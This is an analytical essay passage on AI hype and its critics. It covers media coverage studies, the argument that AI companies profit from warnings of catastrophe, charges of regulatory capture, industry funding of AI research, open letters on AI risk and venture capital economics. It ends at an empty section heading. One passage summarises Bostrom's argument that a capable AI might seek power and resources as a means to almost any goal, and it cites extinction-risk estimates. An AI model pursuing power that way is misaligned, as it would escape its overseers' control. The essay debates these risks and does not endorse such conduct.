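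The team counted a period as hype only if coverage was growing and the language was extravagant. By that standard there was no hype, because coverage had fallen since 2019 and most articles contained neither grand promises nor disappointment. Disappointment was more common than grand promises. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass job losses.

The tone varied greatly with the people quoted:

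| People quoted in the article | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the AI product discussed | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Those people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

"Invested" here includes university researchers who were developing the system. Readers may take a professor for an independent judge even when she is describing her own invention. Still, the table doesn't prove that quoting inventors makes an article favourable. A reporter covering a new medical tool will call its inventors, and one covering police surveillance will call activists, so the subject may explain both the sources and the tone. Reporters can also depart from their sources' views. Of the articles that quoted only invested people, 38% in the New York Times stressed costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

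Bareis describes a different period from Vicsek and colleagues, so their accounts don't contradict each other. Together they suggest that the leading newspapers became excited after the public could try a product, and hadn't spent the previous year preparing readers for it. The sober coverage wasn't always a better guide to what would happen. In June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Wall Street Journal reported researchers' view that it was time to "reset expectations" of AI.

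### Motive and effect

Bareis, following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of bullshit, says that people who spread hype don't exactly lie but don't care whether what they say is true. That may be true of some of them, but their writing alone can't show it, because a sincere believer, an indifferent showman and a liar could all write the same sentence. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Dave Karpf, who has analyzed technology executives' manifestos for years, makes a similar point about an essay by Amodei. He says that readers who trust Amodei will see responsible leadership in it and readers who don't will see "more hucksterdom". Better evidence of motive would come from private messages, what people said before they had anything to gain, and what they have given up for their stated beliefs.

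Analyzing texts doesn't show how they affect readers either. Bareis writes that non-specialists are "highly influenced" by how companies and media present chatbots, but he didn't question any non-specialists. Vicsek and colleagues are more careful, noting that readers rarely just adopt a newspaper's view, and that education, values and experience also affect what they think. To measure the effect of texts, someone has to show different ones to comparable groups and compare their answers.

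### Salesmanship, venture capital and criti-hype

The linguist Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, research director of the Distributed AI Research Institute, think that much of the AI business is a con. In *Foolhardy at best, and deceptive and dangerous at worst*, an extract from their book *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that claims of machine consciousness are a sales tactic. They say that "general intelligence" has no accepted definition and that nobody can measure it, yet people who build and sell language models keep announcing that machines are close to it, or even conscious. They add that these people work in a market where being believed pays. Venture deals in generative AI came to $41.5 billion in 2023.

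Their best evidence is a 2023 paper in which Microsoft researchers said that OpenAI's model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. An early version of the paper took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper editorial defending *The Bell Curve*, a book that attributes differences in intelligence between races mostly to genes. The researchers removed both the citation and the definition after Bender and Hanna told them about the editorial. Critics can fairly ask how the researchers could find signs of something they can't define, but readers don't need a definition of intelligence to test whether GPT-4 solves the problems in the paper.

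Bender and Hanna's evidence on consciousness is weaker. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that the company's language model was sentient. Google denied it and fired him for leaking confidential information. If claims of sentience helped to sell AI, Google had a commercial reason not to deny this one. Bender and Hanna also accept that some of the billionaires who fund AGI sincerely believe in it, so those funders aren't running a con in the usual sense.

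Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, argues that venture capital's business model requires hype, because investors can gain from a company's rising valuation before the company makes a profit. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025) makes a similar argument in *Why Tech Hype Is Rising*. A venture fund needs one of its many investments to grow at least tenfold, so founders exaggerate how far their technology will reach and how inevitable it is. Inflated expectations raise valuations, which attract more money. He concludes that venture capital "structurally depends on hype".

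Venture funds have this incentive with every technology they back, so it can't explain why AI attracted so much more money than the others. Not all the money comes from venture funds, either. Microsoft, which announced a $10 billion partnership with OpenAI in January 2023, can pay out of its own profits. A fund that depends on exaggeration also needs some of its companies to succeed, or later buyers will stop paying.

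The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" for criticism that accepts a promoter's claims about a technology's power but judges the technology bad instead of good. The argument is that critics who can't test a system have to take its maker's word for what it can do. When they then warn the public, they spread the maker's claims to people who would have ignored an advertisement, which makes the maker more credible. Bareis quotes a related phrase from the historian David Brock, "wishful worries", meaning "problems that it would be nice to have".

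Vinsel's argument is a good reason to ask where a critic's estimate of a system's power came from. Criticism adds to the evidence if the critic tested the system or had access to internal data, as METR did at Anthropic, but not if the estimate came from a press release. Bareis goes further, saying that ignoring hypers is an effective way to defeat them because even rational criticism gives them attention. That could work against an empty claim, but if everyone ignored hypers, nobody would find out which claims were empty.

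### The attack on existential risk studies

In *Insidious Imaginaries*, the artist and researcher Dejan Grba (2025) criticises the academic field that studies threats to human survival. He argues that nobody can reliably forecast superintelligence, because intelligence has no precise definition and the event would have no precedent. He adds that the field's central ideas contain hidden value judgements, and that its scholars are mostly white men at wealthy Western institutions whose outlook suits the technology industry. He concludes that the field gives speculation a "veneer of scientific rigor" and should not guide policy. He draws on earlier critiques by Cremer and Kemp and by Schuster and Woods, and notes that some of the critics work in the field themselves.

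The point about value judgements is strong. In an influential 2002 essay, Bostrom counted a permanent failure to reach technological maturity as an existential catastrophe. By that definition, a peaceful and fair society that stopped inventing things would be a disaster of the same kind as a nuclear holocaust.

Grba also objects to calculating expected value, the value of an outcome multiplied by its probability, when nobody knows the probability. Suppose a project has one chance in a billion of making 10¹⁶ future lives possible. Its expected value is 10 million lives, more than the one million that a vaccination programme is certain to save. If the chance is one in a trillion, the expected value falls to 10,000 lives and vaccination is a hundred times better. Nobody could determine from evidence which probability is right.

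But many warnings about AI don't depend on tiny probabilities or distant generations. The safety researcher who left Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%. With about eight billion people alive, a 10% chance means 800 million expected deaths, without counting future generations. People who think 10% is far too high disagree about the evidence, and rejecting Bostrom's ethics won't settle that disagreement.

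Grba also objects that software built to pursue a fixed goal would have no reason to make domination its ultimate purpose. This is compatible with Bostrom's argument, which is that a capable system might seek power and resources as a means because they are useful for almost any goal. Grba is right that forecasts of an unprecedented event can't be calibrated, but this applies just as much to a confident forecast that nothing will happen. He also describes a racist email that Bostrom sent in 1996 and the fraud of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency founder who gave to effective altruist causes. These may affect whom a government should want as an adviser, but they aren't evidence about whether AI is dangerous.

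### Danger as a strategy

In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) compares AI companies with cigarette makers. In December 1953, tobacco executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to evidence of harm by calling for more research. He says AI executives use a new tactic, drawing attention away from present harms by talking about enormous future ones.

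Kayser-Bril concludes, mostly from the timing of events, that talk of existential risk helped the industry to escape regulation. US government papers from 2016 and European Commission papers from 2021 don't list the collapse of society among the risks of AI. In early 2023, politicians were discussing discrimination and deepfakes, and the European Union was negotiating its AI Act. That spring, executives signed warnings about losing control of civilisation, but those who had asked for a pause didn't pause their own work. In September, the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, repeated a warning about the risk of extinction from AI and moments later praised the companies' voluntary rules.

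He admits he has no evidence of a plan, and thinks executives more likely noticed the story's power than met in secret. But the order of events doesn't show that one caused another, and a later case counts against his explanation. Bareis describes SB 1047, a California bill that the Center for AI Safety, the organisation behind the extinction statement, helped to draft. It would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. Big technology companies lobbied against it, and the governor vetoed it in 2024. If companies had spread fear of catastrophe to avoid regulation, that fear had instead led to a bill they opposed.

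### The marketing argument

Kayser-Bril thinks that warnings distract politicians, while others think they sell the product. In *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch" and observes that executives who used to talk about the end of civilisation now talk about the end of office jobs. Critics also often cite GPT-2, a model that OpenAI at first held back in 2019 as too dangerous to release.

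The argument is easy to refute if it says that executives invented a danger they don't believe in. A better version leaves their beliefs out of it:

- **P1:** Anyone who says that a product could end civilisation is also saying that it is extremely powerful.
- **P2:** Investors, customers and recruits want power, and the danger falls on everyone, so each of them bears only a tiny part of it.
- **P3:** A company that calls the technology dangerous and itself careful gives governments and customers a reason to prefer it to its rivals.
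- **P4:** Companies whose leaders talk this way therefore gain money, staff and attention, whether or not the leaders mean it.
- **Conclusion:** The public hears more warnings from AI companies than the evidence alone would produce, and should discount them.

The leaders' sincerity doesn't answer this version of the critics' argument, because a market that rewards alarm will reward sincere alarmists too. But if a company would give the same warning whether or not its product was dangerous, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should neither raise nor lower belief in the danger.

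### The replies

One reply is that the warnings are older than the companies. Grba traces the idea of runaway AI to the computer scientist John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the mid-1940s. Two decades later, Jack Good described how self-improving AI could lead to an "intelligence explosion". Altman wrote in February 2015, some months before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that he was working on AI's risks by 2016, long before he helped to found Anthropic. So nobody made up the fear to sell chatbots, but companies may still repeat the warnings more often once they become profitable, which is all that P4 requires.

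Many of the people who give warnings also have no AI product to sell. Bengio is a university professor, and Hinton no longer works for Google. They gain attention and influence, but the marketing argument is about sales, so it gives no reason to discount their warnings. Some of the companies with the most to sell have played the danger down. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI showing up, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia compared AI to a microwave oven. A defender of the argument could answer that a young company needs to inspire awe, while Microsoft needs to keep cautious business customers calm. That may be true, but if alarm and reassurance both count as salesmanship, nothing an executive says could count against the argument.

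Alarm also invites regulation, and a company that frightens the public can't control what the public will demand. The proposals of September 2026 to ban superintelligence would have stopped the leading companies from building what they had promised investors. Kayser-Bril unintentionally supplies some evidence for this reply when he notes that the nuclear industry always played down the risk of catastrophe. If fear were such good advertising, an industry with a product that frightening would probably have used it.

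The last reply is that AI companies no longer need warnings of catastrophe to attract investors. OpenAI's funding round of April 2025 was worth up to $40 billion, and Anthropic now has billions in revenue. If the warnings had only been a way to raise money, they should have faded as sales grew. Altman's did fade somewhat, but Amodei's became more urgent. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei wrote that he had recently become convinced that companies must slow down.

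Share prices complicate this reply a little. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI*, a newsletter post that draws on Reuters, that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the news of Amodei's November essay. The shares had fallen below their initial price of $83 the week before, but the 8% rise implies that they had already recovered to about $91.50 before traders reacted to the essay. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that the warning frightened investors.

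Together, the replies refute the claim that companies invented the danger, but they only weaken the claim that the market rewards companies for warning about it. Listeners have some reason to discount a warning from a company that profits from seeming powerful, but much less when the same warning comes from Bengio.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies shape the rules meant to control them to suit themselves. Critics made this charge against the November essay, in which Amodei proposed a law for companies at the frontier of AI. The law would require risk assessments, testing, auditing, and outside evaluators working inside the companies. It would also limit how fast AI could be used to improve AI, and slow the advance of the most capable models. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory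 capture". Terry (2026) says in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, a post for the conservative magazine National Review, that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception" outside his company.

Some on the left share the worry. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, published in the left-leaning New Republic after Amodei's September essay, Noah (2026) called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but warned against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Karpf made the most detailed case. He believes that Amodei is sincere, but says that the September proposals all benefited Anthropic, which already did much of what it wanted governments to require of others. He also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling shares.

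Karpf's best example is the outside evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company, and if they earn the same, the money will probably come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Amodei had compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because governments force them to.

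The November plan answers part of this, since Amodei now wants the evaluators written into law. He also proposes a legal wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one, and his defenders can say that the companies with the strongest models have the most to lose from waiting. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks and adopted a waiting period of its own. That period is only 14 days, less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for everyone.

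The speed limit might still protect Anthropic. If every company has to wait equally long, a company that is three months ahead may keep its lead, and a small newcomer will find the audits harder to afford. Karpf reports that Altman and Musk both responded favourably to the September plan. Their responses make it less likely that the plan favours Anthropic alone, but they fit the suspicion that it favours large companies over new ones.

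People who fear AI more than Amodei does complain that he is too optimistic about the danger, whereas Sacks thinks his company exaggerates the need for rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

A rule can benefit a company and still be one the public needs, so the charge of capture doesn't settle whether the law is a good idea. Details such as who chooses and pays the evaluators and whether small developers are exempt matter more. Karpf mentions another test, suggested by Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who wants the commission to hold AI companies liable more aggressively for the harm their products cause. If Anthropic campaigned for that, the charge would be much harder to sustain, because liability could cost Anthropic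 as much as it costs any rival.

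## Funding and publication records: how researchers lend credibility

Most ways researchers vouch for a claim about AI leave a public record. Papers list their authors' employers and often their funders. Professors put company posts, grants and fellowships on their CVs. Parliaments publish testimony, open letters list their signatories, and company registers name founders. Outsiders who can't judge whether AGI is near can still check who has backed which claim and who pays them.

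Signing a letter takes a minute, while a paper takes months and has to get past reviewers. Founding a company takes years, but the founder may become rich, so it is better evidence of conviction than of impartiality. Sceptics start companies too. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 to build one around a different method.

Funding and publication records show who agreed to back a claim, but almost never who refused. A list of signatures doesn't show how many people turned the organisers down, just as a founder who names only the five professors who said yes doesn't reveal how many said no.

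### Who pays for AI research

Industry's share of AI research ranges from 6% to 92%, depending on what one counts. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, attributes 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025 to companies and one to universities working alone. But universities wrote 68.1% of AI publications in 2024, and companies wrote 11.5%.

Bosten and Kleinberg (2025), in *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024*, checked authors' employers in 58,687 papers on language technology, the branch of AI that produced chatbots. Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, applied a stricter test to papers from ten leading conferences, counting only those that thanked a company for money. This undercounts company-funded papers, because some authors forget to mention funding or leave it out.

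| What is counted | Period | Company share |
|---|---|---|
| Notable AI models (Stanford HAI) | 2025 | 92% |
| Language-technology papers with at least one company author (Bosten and Kleinberg) | 2000–2024 | 28%, and over a third in 2024 |
| All AI publications (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 11.5% |
| Papers at ten leading conferences that acknowledge company money (Gnewuch and Ruas) | 2022 | 9%, down from 11% in 2020 |
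| The 100 most-cited AI papers of the year (Stanford HAI) | 2024 | 6%, down from 19% in 2022 |

Outside language technology, companies seem to be publishing relatively less at conferences. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) examined 56,800 papers from five leading conferences and found that the share with a company author had fallen since a peak between 2018 and 2021. Companies also released few details about 2025's notable models. According to Stanford HAI, the developers of 80 of the 95 did not release the training code. Outsiders therefore increasingly learn about the strongest systems from the companies' own announcements, which no independent reviewer has to approve.

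Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with other funding and 10 for papers with none. But funding explains less than 2% of the variance in citations. Gnewuch and Ruas report 13.3% because they misread a correlation of 0.133, which must be squared to give the share of variance. Company-funded papers favour citing other company-funded work, which the researchers describe as increasing insularity, but by the same measure, papers with public funding or no funding favour their own kind even more.

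Counting papers misses money that professors received for their laboratories or as salary in past jobs. For *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding and work histories of computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had received grants or awards from large technology companies. When they also counted student fellowships and any past job, including internships, 125 of 148 (84%) had a tie to these companies.

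These percentages leave out professors whose websites don't say who funds them. The count of grants left out 118 for this reason, so the true share among all 267 professors is between 29%, if none of the 118 had company money, and 73%, if all of them did. The four universities are also among the richest and most famous in the field, and Abdalla and Abdalla warn against applying their figures to academics in general. An internship fifteen years ago is a much weaker tie than a grant that pays for this year's students.

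*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a critical position paper by Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) for AlgorithmWatch, reports that Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research. The foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, grew out of effective altruism. Private investment in AI was far larger, at about $93.5 billion in 2022 alone, according to *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures* (Thais, 2024). But safety research is a small field, so one foundation's opinions can have a large effect on who works in it.

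Loi and colleagues also object to the foundation's political reach. Its fellowship programme placed a fellow with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. The placement shows access, but not whether the fellow changed the senator's mind.

### Does the money change the conclusions?

Medical researchers have tested this by comparing drug and device trials by who paid for them. Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, analysed 48 such comparisons. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that company-sponsored studies were more likely to report that a product worked and less likely to find harm. Cochrane's 2017 update covered 75 comparisons of more than 8,000 trials, and *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* reports that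 its results were the same as or similar to those of earlier reviews.

The amount of company involvement may matter too. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* (Siena et al., 2023) found results that favoured the sponsor in 92% of trials funded only by industry and 80% of those with mixed funding.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of ingredients added to infant formula and reports no significant link between funder and conclusion. However, 32 of the 40 company-sponsored trials (80%) reached a positive conclusion, compared with 7 of the 11 with other declared funding (64%). With only 11 trials in the second group, the comparison could easily miss a real difference of that size.

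The existing counts of AI research don't compare the conclusions of professors who have industry ties with those of professors who don't. Abdalla and Abdalla show that such ties exist and argue from the history of tobacco research that they matter, but don't test whether they affect conclusions. Bosten and Kleinberg leave the question to future work.

The closest thing to a test of whether company-funded studies make AI products look better comes from medicine. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* pools studies of programs that look for broken bones in scans. In the four company-funded studies with usable figures, the programs found 94% of fractures, compared with 89% in 11 other studies. But they also wrongly flagged 14% of patients without a fracture, compared with 10% in the other studies. A program set to flag more scans will catch more fractures and raise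 more false alarms, so the company-funded studies don't clearly make the products look better. Both groups of studies are also small, and their margins of error overlap.

Research on social media shows more clearly what company influence might look like. Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had a recent tie to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20% revealed a tie to readers. Papers with ties were unusually common in research on how users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. This suits the companies because it directs attention to users' behaviour. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they can't tell whether the money changed what scientists studied or went to scientists who already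 had those interests.

Funding can change what a field appears to believe even if it goes only to researchers who already agree with the funder. Suppose 100 honest researchers study whether a product is harmful. Half think it is, half doubt it, and each publishes one paper a year. If a company then gives 20 of the doubters grants that let them publish three papers a year each, the doubters' output rises from 50 papers to 90, while the others still publish 50. Doubters now write 64% of the papers, though nobody has cheated or changed their mind. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) calls this mechanism "industrial selection". A foundation that funds people who already fear AI could have the same effect in the other direction.

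The same essay describes how standards of proof can vary with the question. Researchers at Meta, studying whether the platform improved well-being, accepted results with a p-value below 0.1, meaning that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than one time in ten. In a collaboration with academics on the 2020 US election, a 2.6% reduction in votes for Trump among people who stopped using the platform had a p-value of 0.015. After the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes tested, the p-value was 0.076, and they did not count the result as significant, though it would have passed the 0.1 threshold. Adjusting for many tests is good practice, so the example is clearer evidence of inconsistency between the two studies than of a motive.

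To apply the lesson from medicine to AI, we also have to decide which conclusion a funder wants. A drug company wants research to show that its drug works and is safe. An AI company presumably wants to hear that its model is capable, but it might want to hear that the model is safe or, if the marketing argument is right, that it is frighteningly powerful. Readers who discount a professor's view because of a company grant should be able to say which way they think the grant biased it.

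### Exaggeration inside universities

Researchers can exaggerate even when no company is involved. In the medical journal *BMJ*, Sumner and colleagues (2014) compared 462 press releases on health research from 20 leading UK universities with the papers they described and the news stories that followed. About 40% of the releases gave more direct advice than the paper did, 33% made stronger claims about cause and effect, and 36% of those on animal research exaggerated what it meant for people.

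News stories tended to repeat the exaggeration in press releases. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81% of the stories did too, compared with 18% when the release was accurate. Journalists may add errors, but this suggests that much of the exaggeration people blame on newspapers was already in the university's press release. The study can't prove that the releases caused the exaggeration in the news stories, since some findings may be easy for anyone to overstate.

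In *Claims of causality in health news* (2019), a randomised trial on which Sumner also worked, Adams and colleagues tested whether cautious press releases get ignored, as press officers might argue. They suggested more cautious wording for some of 312 releases from nine press offices. News outlets covered 55% of the releases assigned cautious headlines and claims, and 55% of the others.

The trial was less conclusive about whether cautious press releases lead to cautious news headlines. Headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories based on releases assigned to the cautious group and 52% of the rest. The gap was much wider, 60% against 32%, between releases that were actually cautious and those that were not. But this second comparison was not randomized, because press offices could reject the suggestions.

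Scientists' writing has also become more promotional. Vinkers and colleagues (2015) searched the abstracts in PubMed, a database of medical research, for positive words such as "novel", "robust" and "unprecedented". These words appeared in 2.0% of abstracts in the late 1970s and 17.5% in 2014. Millar and colleagues (2022) found a similar rise in the abstracts of successful grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health.

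Promotional language may help researchers win grants. In *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (2024), Peng and colleagues compared funded and rejected grant applications and found that those with many promotional words were up to twice as likely to be funded. But applications with more promotional words also proposed more innovative work and, when funded, led to more influential papers, so the language was partly a real signal of quality.

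Exaggerated claims about AI are often about performance. Thais defines AI hype as claims without proper empirical or theoretical support, and argues that researchers are a main source of it. They test systems in tidy conditions, leave out how uncertain the results are, and describe a test score as if it were the ability the test is named after. Funders in the field also expect quick results and novelty, which rewards researchers for overstating progress and playing down safety and reliability problems.

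One of Thais's examples is Niven and Kao's study of BERT, a Google language model. BERT scored 77% on a test of understanding arguments, only three points below untrained people. Niven and Kao found that it was relying on clues in the wording, such as the word "not". When they rewrote the questions so that the clues no longer helped, BERT did no better than guessing. The 77% was accurate, but anyone who had reported that BERT understood arguments would have been wrong.

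In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan gathered reports of leakage, in which a program gets information during training that it shouldn't have, for instance because the same cases appear in the training data and the test. They found it in 294 papers across 17 fields, and in some cases it made the results look far too good. Nagendran and colleagues (2020) reviewed 81 studies that compared AI with doctors at reading medical images. In 61 of the abstracts, the researchers said the AI did at least as well, but only nine of the 81 studies tested it on patients as they came in, instead of on old records.

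Neither review shows how common unsupported claims are in AI as a whole. Kapoor and Narayanan collected known failures, so they can't say what share of all papers fail. Thais argues from examples, some of which are now out of date. Thais did not expect reliable driverless cars in the near future, but driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, and current models do very well at mathematics that 2024 models could not do.

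Academic and company papers also seem about equally easy to check. Coakley and colleagues recorded which of seven kinds of information papers gave that others need to repeat the work, such as code, data and hardware. They compared the two groups on each item by conference and year. Academic papers did better in 177 of the 378 comparisons and company papers in 200, which is consistent with chance. Since 2018, company papers have usually been slightly ahead.

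Coakley and colleagues estimate that, across the field, the share of papers whose results others could reproduce rose from 28% in 2014 to 64% in 2024. The estimate is very rough because it depends on an earlier attempt to reproduce 22 papers, which succeeded for six of the seven that shared both code and data and five of the 15 that shared only data. The increase in sharing behind the estimate is well documented, however. The estimate does not cover models that companies announce without a paper.

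### Four open letters

The most famous endorsements in AI are signed letters. Over three years, researchers signed letters presenting powerful AI as close and dangerous, but they also signed one attacking a politician for saying something similar.

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a letter warning of "human-competitive intelligence" and asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, among them Bengio, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Musk, who registered his own AI company, xAI, that same month. Early versions of the list contained false signatures, including LeCun's.

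People signed the letter for different reasons. For *Why They're Worried* (2023), two MIT students, Struckman and Kupiec, wrote to the first hundred signatories. Relatively few of those who answered feared that AI would soon threaten humanity, and many didn't expect a pause to happen. The organisers also used the work of people who had not signed to make the letter seem credible. Its first footnote cites "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Several co-authors, including Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, publicly rejected the letter. They thought it hyped imaginary minds and ignored harm to living people.

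The Center for AI Safety avoided such disagreements by asking for much less. Its statement of 30 May 2023 said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people signed at first, including Bengio, Hinton (who had just left Google), and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement thus had the backing of both company leaders and independent professors.

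The statement gives no date or probability, so someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% and someone who put it at 50% could both sign it. It is good evidence that many leading researchers took the risk seriously, but not that they thought extinction was likely or near. It also doesn't show what a typical researcher thinks, because the signatories were self-selected. Surveys are better suited to that question.

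In November 2025 dozens of scientists and other scholars signed a letter asking Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, to retract a claim about AI. She had said in May that officials used to expect AI to approach human reasoning around 2050 and now expected it in 2026. The signatories objected that the Commission had relied on remarks by the heads of technology companies, which they regarded as marketing rather than science.

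They had a good point about sources, because a government should have better grounds for a forecast than the opinions of people who sell the product. Von der Leyen's forecast may have been hype when she made it, but at the end of 2026 it looks better than they expected. Current models still make odd mistakes, but "approach human reasoning" fairly describes what they do in mathematics and programming.

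In the fourth letter, "Pacing the Frontier" (28 July 2026), more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. These employees can see unreleased models, which most signatories of the earlier letters could not. They also asked for something that might slow their employers down, so the letter is harder to dismiss as advertising.

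However, they took less of a risk than employees who criticise their company alone, since a company can't easily dismiss hundreds of people at once, and within two months their own chief executives were also calling for slower development. Many employees didn't sign, and the list doesn't show whether they disagreed, feared the consequences or never saw the letter. The signers also work in the same offices and read the same internal reports, so their 1,100 signatures are far from independent evidence.

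### When the experts work for the companies

A reader who ignored every researcher with a tie to industry would have few experts left. Abdalla and Abdalla looked at professors who had published on the ethics of AI. Of the 33 whose financial history they could establish, 32 had at some point received a grant, a fellowship or pay from a large technology company, so a strict rule would exclude all but one.

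Industry employs so many AI experts because it has the jobs and the computers. MIT Sloan summarises research by Thompson and Ahmed, who found that about 70% of people with a doctorate in AI go to work in private industry, up from 20% two decades earlier, and that companies' models were on average 29 times larger than universities'. A university can't build its own copy of the largest AI models and often can't examine the originals without the company's permission, whereas a university hospital can run its own trial of a company's drug.

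Researchers with ties don't always say what their funders would like. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 paper by Joy Buolamwini of MIT and Gebru, who was then at Microsoft, showed that commercial face-analysis programs, including Microsoft's, made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. But Gebru's later career shows the danger of relying on such researchers. She lost her job at Google in 2020 after refusing to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper. Employees who notice this may choose safer subjects, and publication records won't show which papers they decided not to write.

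Universities still have researchers who work apart from the companies. *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration* (2026) reports that academic institutions produce the most AI preprints (papers posted before formal review), and that they write papers with companies much less often than they would if authors chose collaborators at random. These academics can find mistakes in a company's published reasoning, but they are less able to judge claims about unreleased systems.

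Bosten and Kleinberg propose requiring a statement of interests with every paper. The main association for language technology had no such requirement when they wrote. This would help, but someone would have to check the statements. In the social media study, Bak-Coleman and colleagues found recent company ties for 42% of the 227 papers whose authors had declared no competing interests. Abdalla and Abdalla doubt that disclosure is enough and favour cutting or sharply limiting the financial ties. For AI, that would work only if governments also paid for the computers and secured access to the companies' models, because independent researchers would otherwise have little to study.

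## Market evidence: what an investor's backing says about a claim

An investor can expect to profit from backing a claim that is probably false. A large investment in an AI company therefore does not show that the investor believes what the company says about its technology, even though investors can look inside the company before they invest and lose money if they judge badly.

### How a venture fund earns its return

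A venture fund collects money from pension funds, universities and rich individuals, and uses it to buy stakes in young companies. Suppose a fund buys twenty stakes at $10 million each, with these results:

| What happens to the company | Companies | Cost | Money returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| It fails | 15 | $150 million | $0 |
| It returns what the stake cost | 4 | $40 million | $40 million |
| It returns thirty times the cost | 1 | $10 million | $300 million |
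| Whole fund | 20 | $200 million | $340 million |

The fund makes $140 million even though three-quarters of its companies fail. If its one big winner also failed, the fund would lose $160 million.

Even so, this is a modest result. If the money takes ten years to come back, the fund has earned about 5% a year before fees. *Venture Capitalist Certification in Initial Public Offerings* (Megginson and Weiss, 1991) reports that venture investors expected 25% to more than 50% a year, depending on how early they invested. Over ten years, money grows about ninefold at 25% a year and about 58-fold at 50%. A fund with such targets prefers a company that will probably fail but might become enormous to one that will probably double in value, which is why critics say that venture capital depends on hype.

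If an investment returns fifty times the stake when the company succeeds and nothing when it fails, the investor breaks even on average at a 2% chance of success. An investor who puts the chance at 5% can therefore expect the company to fail and still consider it a good investment. The founder's claim might be even less likely to be true, because some companies succeed by selling something other than what they first promised.

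Investors who can sell early need even less confidence. If a company's valuation triples within a year, someone who paid $10 million for a stake can sell half of it to a later investor for $15 million, making a profit before anyone knows whether the technology works. Tender offers let shareholders sell before a company is listed on a stock exchange. Carta's *State of Private Markets*, a review of 2025 by a firm that keeps share records for start-ups, counts 396 tender offers that year, 62% more than in 2024. The sellers often include employees, so the count doesn't show how often venture funds sell their stakes.

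Backing can still carry a lot of information. According to Megginson and Weiss, venture capitalists typically fund less than 1% of the proposals they receive. Suppose 5 of 1,000 proposals would succeed, and an investor funds 10, including 2 of those 5. A company she funds has a 20% chance of success, 40 times the average for all the proposals. Her backing is strong evidence that the company is better than most of those she turned down, but it will probably fail.

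### What a respected backer is worth

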